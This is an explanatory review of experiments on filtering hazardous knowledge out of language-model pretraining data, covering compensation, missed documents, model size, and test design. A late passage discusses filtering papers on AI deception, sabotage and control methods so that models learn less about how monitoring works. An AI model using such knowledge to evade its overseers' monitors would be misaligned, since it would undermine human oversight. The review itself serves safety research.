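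Later work gives reasons to doubt the details. *Under the Influence* reports that documents supporting the right answer to a factual question were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. The models might have learned the other facts indirectly, or the influence estimates might be wrong. The paper also cites a study in which keyword search was better than one kind of influence function at finding the documents that state a fact.

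Influence functions assume that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop training large models before that. The usual corrections for this make the method estimate something slightly different from the effect of removing a document. *Under the Influence* tested three versions of the method and found that high-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

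The removal experiments are firmer evidence because they involve retraining models, and they support the same conclusion. Models could often use a grammatical construction even when all direct examples of it had been removed from their training data, but they learned few facts about people and places whose names had been removed.

Suppose 20 documents teach a fact, 20,000 teach a skill, and a filter catches 90 percent of each. That leaves two documents that teach the fact, which may be too few for the model to learn it, and 2,000 that teach the skill, which is probably plenty. In practice the filter would catch far fewer than 90 percent of the documents that teach the skill, because many of them would be about other subjects.

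## What happened when hazardous knowledge was filtered out?

Filtering has removed hazardous knowledge well in some experiments and barely at all in others. In the most thorough public study, filtered models could recall almost none of the targeted biology. A filter at Anthropic removed about a third of the hazardous knowledge its test measured, and OpenAI saw no clear effect after halving some of its biology data. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the filters and tests were so different. But none of these experiments was designed to test whether the models had learned the same things from the remaining data.

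### The clearest success

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion contained much more science and many more question-and-answer examples. One training run took about five days on 128 graphics processors.

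The filter targeted the biology that WMDP tests. Another language model picked technical terms for the filter's word list from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject, and the team dropped those that were too common in other biology papers, leaving 6,178. The list caught 98 percent of the targeted documents in a labelled sample, but when the sample included web pages, over half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list removed 8.42 percent of documents, about 34.5 million, from the main part of training. In the final part, the list alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96 percent.

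The team tested the models in two ways. The first was an ordinary multiple-choice test, minus the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model was given only the question, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each of four answers separately. They counted the model as right if the correct answer had the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 percent on both tests, but in the second the model can't compare the options.

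| Filter, main part of training | Filter, final part | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, no options shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

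When the models were not given the options, every filtered model scored about the same as guessing. The test had 1,076 questions, so a guesser's score would typically vary by about 1.3 points through luck. General ability hardly changed. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, and the average over four general tests was between 55.5 and 57.9 percent for the filtered models, compared with 56.1 percent for the unfiltered one.

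The multiple-choice results look much less impressive. With the word list used throughout, the share of the margin above chance that survived was

(35.4 − 25) / (43.0 − 25) ≈ 0.58

and for the four filters it ranged from 50 to 65 percent. A likely reason is that a model can use general biology to rule out some of the options. Someone who has never read about Bhutan can still pick its capital from Thimphu, Lima, Oslo and Cairo. This is a real ability, but it would be much less useful to an attacker, who has no list of options to choose from.

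On the test without options, even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so a model with partial knowledge could easily appear to have none.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because filtering left them with less practice at multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 such questions, excluding any that the word list flagged. Both gained about two points on the hazard test and the filtered model was still about ten points behind, so lack of practice explains little of the gap.

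### What later training revealed

The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning on the missing subject, and still trailed the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps. The team estimates that this is more than ten times the fine-tuning that the best safeguards added after pretraining can withstand. The researchers note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred could probably run many more. They think good data on the subject would be harder to get than computing power.

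The filtered models relearned the subject slowly, so they had probably learned little of it from other text. This is some evidence against the idea that other data makes up for what was removed. Their hazard scores did not rise after the same amount of training on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

However, the open-book test showed that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. None of the defences the team tried, including combinations of filtering and later safeguards, stopped every attack.

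The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology to the training text. It expected these to lower the hazard scores further, but the models often scored higher than with filtering alone. The team suspects that the biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions, so a filtered model's score can apparently rise without the model learning anything true about the subject.

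It is unclear how far these results apply to stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one scored above 50 percent on the original WMDP biology questions, while popular open models of similar or smaller size scored between 61 and 72 percent. A model that knows less biology in general also has less knowledge it can use to make up for the filtered data.

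### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Also in August 2025, Chen and colleagues published Anthropic's experiment. Their filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

The filter left about two thirds of the margin above chance, but both scores, 33.7 percent without filtering and 30.8 percent with it, are uncertain by 0.4 points. If both errors worked in the filter's favour, the surviving share would be

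(30.4 − 25) / (34.1 − 25) ≈ 0.59

and if both worked against it, the share would be

(31.2 − 25) / (33.3 − 25) ≈ 0.75

The two filters may have worked about equally well, although Chen and colleagues' result seems far worse than O'Brien and colleagues' near-chance results. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. On O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, 50 to 65 percent of the margin survived, which is only a little better than Chen and colleagues' two thirds. Some of that two thirds may be educated guessing, but Chen and colleagues published no scores for questions without answer options.

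The Anthropic team chose its filter from several candidates. The most accurate was a large language model that rated each document against a written description of harmful content. It scored 0.96 on a measure that combines recall and precision, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team ran the small model on everything and tried adding the large one as a second step.

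Models trained on the output of this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. One possible reason is the difference between real and synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a written description may be too crude to capture what makes a document harmful, and that a scorer learns this better from examples.

Compensation alone can't explain the increase, since making up for a lost ability would at most restore the original score. Random variation or the documents that replaced the removed ones might explain it.

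The test used to compare the scorers was also rather easy. Its harmful documents were answers a language model gave to questions from WMDP, the benchmark the team later used to test the filtered models. A scorer that detects such answers may still miss the same information in a news story or a forum post.

At the threshold the team chose, the filter caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, science, code or prose. Maths results were too noisy to show a pattern. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the material being filtered out.

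### Why Anthropic relied on classifiers instead

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filters had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these filters, but that an effective one would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists.

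Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering out data that teaches this kind of research, but that did not give it enough assurance. The company instead relies on classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Developers can update classifiers quickly when someone finds a way around them.

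Wei's account is compatible with Anthropic's 2025 experiment, though it sounds more negative, because the two addressed different questions. Chen and colleagues asked whether a filter could reduce hazardous knowledge without harming other abilities, and found that it could. Wei asked whether filtering could make a model unhelpful to someone trying to build a weapon. A filter that removes a third of the measured margin could achieve what Chen and colleagues were testing for and still leave the model helpful to that person.

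O'Brien replied that the account was useful but left out too much to settle the matter, including how much each filter had reduced the model's hazardous abilities and its knowledge of related science. He agreed that simple filters would probably struggle to remove a narrow subject precisely. But he thought the loss to science might be avoidable if only a small group of specialists needed the missing knowledge. A developer could release a filtered model to the public, then train a second version on the removed text for registered researchers.

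Training two large models from scratch for this would be expensive, and each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument". The post describes an alternative from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which was developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. The method adds several groups of artificial neurons to a model, each reserved for a subject with both helpful and harmful uses. When the training text is about virology, for example, only the virology group learns from it. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users.

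In tests with four such subjects, deleting a group removed the corresponding knowledge about as well as filtering did. The team measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models.

This method doesn't prevent compensation either, because the rest of the model still learns from all the other text. Anything that text teaches about virology remains after the virology group is removed. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

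Classifiers have a different weakness, because they work only while they are running. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for those conversations, over 11 months. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem because a model's ignorance doesn't have to be switched on. The case for filtering is stronger still for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers.

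### Half the biology data at OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about its filters, but it has published a negative result. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filter to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data, according to model documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). One researcher told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Also in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that no model provider had described how its filter worked, how much text it removed or what effect it had.

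Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, besides using the filter, OpenAI cut several biology-related pretraining datasets to about half their size. To see whether this mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on general tests, so the team expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It didn't, and the team concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

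O'Brien wrote soon afterwards that it was hard to square this with the positive results from his own team and Anthropic. The amount removed may explain much of the difference. Suppose ten pages state the same fact and a developer deletes each with a probability of one half. The chance that all ten disappear is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. On average five copies remain, which may well be enough for a large model to learn the fact, much as half the normal amount of an enzyme is often enough for a cell. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if nearly all the text were gone.

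The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of the GPT-4o filter. A proper test would need an otherwise identical version of gpt-oss trained without the filter, but Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a different model. Two models with similar scores on general tests can still differ in how well they learned biology, for reasons unrelated to the halved datasets.

### Moonshot's partly filtered hacker

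The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a more direct comparison in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the ability of its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the exercises for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot tried to preserve the model's general programming skills.

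In Moonshot's internal test, the models had to find and exploit weaknesses in software in a controlled environment. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the safety measures. Guessing should rarely succeed at such tasks, so if chance is near zero, the share of the ability that survived was

81 / 90.5 ≈ 0.90

The filtered model also still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak".

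Compensation is a plausible explanation. Finding flaws in programs draws on the same understanding of code as writing them, and Moonshot deliberately kept the data that teaches that understanding. In earlier experiments, too, filtering removed general skills less effectively than isolated facts. But the filter may also have missed a lot of relevant text, since ordinary programming advice often discusses security. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

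### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Tool use is the easiest explanation to rule out for the results of the two experiments from August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues used closed-book questions, and Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so any ability that remained after filtering must have come from the models' weights or from clues in the questions. Wei's argument about tools concerns how people will use future models and does not explain these scores.

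O'Brien now takes tools more seriously. In 2025 his team noted that giving a model a dangerous document might add little, because an attacker could read it themselves. In autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that this view had relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. By the same reasoning, a model that knows nothing about a subject could help an attacker who supplies the information. He now worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture", and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

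The evidence also partly separates guessing from recall. O'Brien's models lost nearly all of their measured knowledge when they could not see the answer options, so much of their remaining multiple-choice score probably came from eliminating wrong options. Some of that elimination may count as weak compensation, as other educated guesses do. Separating guessing from recall in the Anthropic result would require a second test.

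Missed documents are harder to rule out. They can weaken a filter a lot even if the model doesn't compensate. In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, researchers varied how much of the target text they had correctly labelled for removal. Filtering raised the model's error on the subject by about 0.3 when they had labelled half of the text, and by about half as much when they had labelled only a quarter.

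O'Brien and colleagues' 98 percent recall could overstate the true recall on the web. The targeted documents in their sample were scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the word list had already flagged, so the figure doesn't account for web pages that the list missed. Still, the near-chance scores suggest that the models learned little from what remained.

The two models' filters differed in the final part of training, where the word list alone removed nearly twice as many documents as the word list combined with the classifier. The model with the stricter filter scored 35.4 percent and the other 34.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If some multiple-choice ability had survived mainly because the filters missed documents, the stricter filter should have lowered the score. This is only weak evidence that the ability came from general biology,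 because both models had the same strict filter for the first 500 billion tokens, so there may have been little left to catch.

| Result | Share of the ability that survived | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, no options shown | About none | None needed, though the test may miss partial knowledge |
| O'Brien and colleagues, options shown | 50–65% | Elimination using general biology, other compensation, missed text |
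| Chen and colleagues | About 67% | The same, in unknown proportions |
| Wallace and colleagues | No visible loss | Half the reduced data remained, the models differed in other ways, compensation |
| Moonshot | About 90% | Missed text, compensation, possibly tools |

None of these experiments shows with any confidence whether models learned from hazardous text the filters missed or compensated by learning from related text. Telling these apart would require removing the indirect evidence as well as the direct evidence, as Misra and Mahowald did for "a beautiful five days". Wei reports that narrow filters did little, which could equally be because models compensated from neighbouring science or because the filters missed much of the relevant text.

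### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering seems to work worse on behaviour than on knowledge. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and a separate team led by Li each trained models on text with toxic or otherwise harmful material removed. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on the harmful text. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

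O'Brien and colleagues tested this further with two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, which had similar general abilities. When the team tried to make them comply with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the other, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one kind of prompt.

To reconcile this with their own success, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not dispositions, such as a tendency to be toxic or to comply with any request. Precise knowledge, such as the year a village hall opened, comes from a small part of the training text, and a model that never saw it can't give the right answer. A disposition needs no particular information, so a model can be rude using words it learned from harmless text such as recipes.

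The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours.

The hypothesis fits the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it cleanly. O'Brien's biology models and Maini's models differed in size, training data and filter, and only Maini's had been trained to follow instructions. The tests differed too, because a biology question has one correct answer, while a model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. A fairer experiment would remove one body of facts and one kind of behaviour from the same corpus, using filters that catch the same share of their targets, and train otherwise identical models.

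Skills resemble both facts and dispositions. Writing working code requires precision, as recalling a fact does, but a model can learn it from a huge variety of text, as it can learn a disposition. Moonshot's result suggests that such skills may be about as hard to filter out as behaviour.

This distinction also matters for a proposal by Chen and colleagues to remove research papers that describe how AI systems might deceive people or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it. Wei also does not rule out filtering papers about methods for controlling untrustworthy AI. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, such a filter could keep a model from learning how a particular monitoring system works, but it would be much less likely to make the model honest.

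## Do larger models compensate more?

O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve, but most experiments comparing models of different sizes suggest the opposite. In language models of up to 5 billion parameters, filtering out a broad subject hurt performance more in larger models than in smaller ones. The clearest exception is translation, which a larger model learned fairly well even after researchers removed the translated sentences they could find. Nobody has published such a comparison for models near the size of today's strongest.

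Filtering could plausibly affect larger models either less or more than small ones. A larger model usually learns more from each example, so a few missed documents, or a few hints in other text, might be enough to teach it a subject that the filter was meant to remove. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. But a larger model would also have learned much more from the text that was removed. A small model learns little specialist knowledge even from unfiltered data, so filtering hardly changes what it knows.

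Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide some support for the first expectation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, although they studied filters for low-quality text, not hazardous text. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample once they had trained for long enough.

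The team also added web pages with their words shuffled. These pages made the smallest models worse, but with enough training, most amounts of them improved a 330-million-parameter model. Mohri and colleagues point out that a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still contains both "France" and "Paris". A larger model may be able to use even this weak connection. However, the team measured how well models predicted text in general, not whether they recovered a subject removed from their training data.

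### Removing medicine one word at a time

Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size by removing medical content from educational web pages. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text. Some models trained on the unfiltered text. For others, a classifier removed either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens.

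They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

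The two figures make the methods look more different than they are, because extra compute reduces a model's error slowly. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the error by 3.5 percent. A factor of 7,000 is about 12.8 doublings and a factor of 30 is about 4.9, so the filtered models' errors, relative to the unfiltered model's, would be

1 / 0.965^12.8 ≈ 1.58 for tokens

1 / 0.965^4.9 ≈ 1.19 for documents

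Token filtering would raise the error by 58 percent and document filtering by 19 percent. The first increase is about three times the second, although the slowdown from token filtering is over 200 times the slowdown from document filtering.

Both slowdowns grew with model size. This trend was shown only for text prediction, because the smaller models, even unfiltered, did too badly on medical exams for their scores to be informative. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. When they answered health questions in their own words, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

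Rathi and Radford got these results with an imperfect classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When they added random errors to its decisions, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. Removing more text made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but the model also lost some knowledge of other subjects.

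### How a wider gap can hide a growing ability

As a filtered model grows, it can know more about the removed subject and still fall further behind an unfiltered model. Dividing the filtered model's training compute by its slowdown gives the compute an unfiltered model would need to know as much about that subject. The figures in this example are made up.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
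| Training compute | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Slowdown | 10 | 100 |
| Compute of an equally good unfiltered model | 100 | 1,000 |

The slowdown is ten times as large for the larger model, but the larger model still has more medical knowledge than the smaller one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models followed this pattern, getting better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models did.

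The gap between filtered and unfiltered models shows how much the filter achieves, but a developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs to measure its absolute ability. A gap that widens with model size also doesn't show that larger models compensate less. Larger filtered models might learn more from indirect evidence than smaller ones do, while unfiltered models of the same size gain even more from the direct evidence.

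Roland and colleagues also found that the gap widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest this is because a small model gets better at any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from almost any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from knowledge of the subject itself, which it can't get from the remaining text. They did not test this explanation, and they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

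### The same trend in protein models

Filtering also became more effective with size in models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data of some. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered models of the same size at predicting viral proteins, but about as good with other proteins. The gap on viral proteins generally grew with model size.

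The team also measured how well the models ranked mutations by their effects, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore made about a third of the usual gain:

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 0.36

On other proteins they made 99 percent of it. The first figure is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 13 to 60 percent, but it shows an ability improving while the gap widens. The filter had removed everything labelled as viral, so much of the improvement probably came from the remaining data, which would count as compensation.

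Other results suggest that this compensation was limited. When the team removed only some groups of viral proteins, the models got worse mainly at those groups, so data on the other groups did not make up for the loss. In the 650-million-parameter models, using a broader filter that removed 42 times as many proteins increased the damage by a factor of only about 1.6.

But even for the largest models, retraining to restore the missing ability cost less than 80 dollars in computing, not counting the work of finding suitable data. Although this retraining is not compensation, its low cost makes the filter a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

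Larger models needed more training to recover what filtering had removed, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The studies differ on whether the training needed also grew as a share of the original training. That share rose with size for the protein models but fell for Rathi and Radford's medical models. One possible reason is that all the protein models trained on the same amount of data, whereas the larger medical models trained on more.

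Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single model design, and stopped training earlier than the design's original developers did. The gap was still widening at that point, so longer training might have made filtering look more effective. They also measured skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

### Translation with the translated sentences removed

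GPT-2 learned its basic French from scraps of French in English pages, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" (an example from Rathi and Radford), so this was not compensation. The translation skill of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, is harder to explain because nobody had deliberately trained it to translate. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in 44 languages. Only 0.34 percent of the documents and document fragments they examined contained such a pair.

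They then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without this text. The table shows BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt. BLEU is a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher scores are better.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 24.0 |
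| Translated sentences removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All text identified as containing another language removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translated sentences, the smaller model kept 41 percent of its score and the larger one more than 90 percent. Without any text identified as containing another language, the smaller model kept 9 percent and the larger one 72 percent. The models differed less when the prompt included five sample translations, where removing the translated sentences lowered the smaller model's score by 5.9 points and the larger one's by 3.0.

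The larger model clearly coped better, but compensation may explain only part of its advantage. Briakou and colleagues acknowledge that their language detector missed some text, and suggest that a larger model learns more from these leftovers, which would not be compensation. They also suggest that a larger model makes better use of similarities between languages, which would be compensation, since the model trained only on supposedly English text could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

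These models are old, and both sizes trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one. But the result still needs explaining, because it is the opposite of what happened with medicine and viral proteins.

The most likely reason is that the filters left different amounts of related text. The removed translations made up about 0.5 percent of the training examples, and plenty of separate French and English text remained. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, which left little from which to learn the details. Larger models may therefore compensate better when a filter removes only the most direct examples of a general skill, and lose more when it removes a whole body of knowledge. To test this, researchers would have to vary model size and filter breadth while keeping the subject the same.

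### What a 99 percent filter leaves behind

A filter can miss a lot of text even when its recall is excellent. If a corpus contains a million documents about a subject and the filter catches 99 percent of them, it misses

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10,000

How much a model learns from those 10,000 documents depends partly on how many facts they cover. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 facts, with one fact per document, each fact still appears in ten documents. If they cover only 100 facts, each fact appears in 100 documents.

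*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on quiz questions depends on the number of relevant training documents. A document counted as relevant if it named both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

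Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in the number of documents containing a fact. A filter with 99 percent recall would cut that number from 10,000 to 100, which is two tenfold steps, so accuracy would fall from 55 to 35 percent. Accuracy would drop by about a third, even though 99 percent of the documents were removed.

This calculation is only a rough guide because the counts include many irrelevant documents. Only a third of the documents that the researchers checked contained enough information to answer the question. But the link between documents and accuracy seems to be causal. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the relevant documents for some of the questions, it did much worse on those that originally had many. Question difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because people did best on the questions with the fewest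 documents.

Larger models did better on rare facts too, but they improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to reach a competitive score through size alone on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They based this estimate on models from 2022, and developers have since improved training in other ways.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared in the pretraining data strongly predicted whether a model could recall it across languages, from early in training. *LMEnt* showed that other factors matter too.

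Larger models also seem to need fewer mentions. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how often two names must appear together before a model represents the relation between them in a simple, regular way. Two models, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, needed far fewer appearances together than one with 1 billion, though the researchers caution that three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

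*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives a more precise estimate from invented biographies mixed into web text. The frequency at which models reliably learned a biography followed a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 1.15. On this estimate, a model ten times as large could learn facts that are

10^1.15 ≈ 14

times rarer. To keep such facts just out of reach, a developer would have to reduce the share of documents the filter misses from 1 percent to about 0.07 percent, which means raising recall from 99 to 99.93 percent. Real facts are less uniform than invented biographies, so the exact figures matter less than the direction. The same leftovers could teach a larger model more.

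### Confining knowledge instead of removing it

A developer could also accept that some labels will be wrong and try to limit the damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training. Roland and colleagues' later removable modules build on the same idea.

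In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They handled each article in training according to its label.

| Label | Parts of the model in use | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved part only |
| Uncertain | All | All |
| Not biology | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |

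The reserved part of the model had already specialised in biology, so it absorbed most of what unlabelled biology articles taught, even though those articles could have taught any part of the model. Deleting the reserved part then removed much of the knowledge from those articles.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model that read children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the language to be removed, but they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The share of the unlabelled text that had effectively leaked into the rest of the model was

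965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent. With filtering, the model would simply have trained on all 144 million tokens. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging if larger models really do learn more from missed text.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the model ended up knowing less biology than both a model trained without biology articles and a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. It knew more about the last three subjects than the second of those models. The method therefore seems to have kept some of the other knowledge in articles on those subjects while discarding much of their biology. It also slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 percent.

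Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage in a model with 800 million parameters when half the training data had no labels. On the unwanted subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training. Their own model, with its removable modules deleted, performed only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through.

Like Roland and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues evaluated their models only by how well they predicted text. They call their experiments a proof of concept and note that biology made up about 4 percent of their training text, probably much more than a hazardous subject would. They also expect that, as with filtering, a user could still put the missing information in the prompt.

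### Why frontier models may behave differently

The most capable models are far larger than any in these comparisons. PaLM already had about a hundred times as many parameters as Roland and colleagues' largest model. A trend that holds up to 5 billion parameters might continue, level off or reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become more effective as models grow, up to a point, and then less effective once models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses or from a few that a search tool finds.

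Developers also train frontier models differently from the models in these studies. Rathi and Radford, like Roland and colleagues, matched the amount of text to each model's size to minimize error for a given amount of compute. Mohri and colleagues note that developers now often train on more text than this, which makes a model cheaper to run for the same ability. Longer training widened the gap in the protein models, but it could also help a language model learn from the rare dangerous text that remains after filtering.

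After pretraining, developers teach models to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. This reasoning might let a model combine pieces of knowledge that it could not combine in a single step. None of the comparisons tested this, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation they achieved.

The evidence from commercial models, including OpenAI's comparison, Moonshot's hacking test and Wei's account of filtering at Anthropic, is less encouraging. But none of it compares the same filter across models of different sizes, so it can't show whether size was the reason.

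Even a very large slowdown might leave a frontier model with considerable knowledge. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If filtering out medicine had slowed PaLM's learning of it by a factor of 7,000, PaLM would have known about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with

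2.5 × 10^24 / 7,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10^20

operations. That is roughly what Rathi and Radford's largest model would have needed, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter. So a filtered PaLM might have known as much medicine as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters, which is not much. A model trained with a thousand times PaLM's compute would know considerably more unless the slowdown had also grown about a thousandfold, and nobody has measured the slowdown at anything like that scale.

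## Which experiments detect compensation?

The most direct test for compensation is to remove the direct and indirect evidence about a subject, first separately and then together. If the model compensates, removing both lowers its score far more than you would expect from the separate removals. But other factors can also keep a score high after filtering or lower it, and each needs a separate check.

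| Possible mistake | Check in genetics | Closest experiment on training text |
|---|---|---|
| The target was still there | Measure the missing protein | Read a sample of the filter's decisions (*Under the Influence*) |
| Any removal would have done the same | Inject an altered agent that can't bind the gene | Remove as much random text (Dai and colleagues) |
| Too little was removed | Lower the gene's activity in steps | Remove more and more text about a fact (Oji and colleagues) |
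| Another source took over | Disable both genes | Remove direct and indirect evidence (Misra and Mahowald) |
| The test was misleading | Try many growth conditions | Ask with and without answer options (O'Brien and colleagues) |
| One model was a fluke | Use several strains or cell lines | Vary starting weights and model size |
| Something else caused the drop | Put the gene back | Put the text back (Yang and colleagues) |

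### Checking that the text is gone

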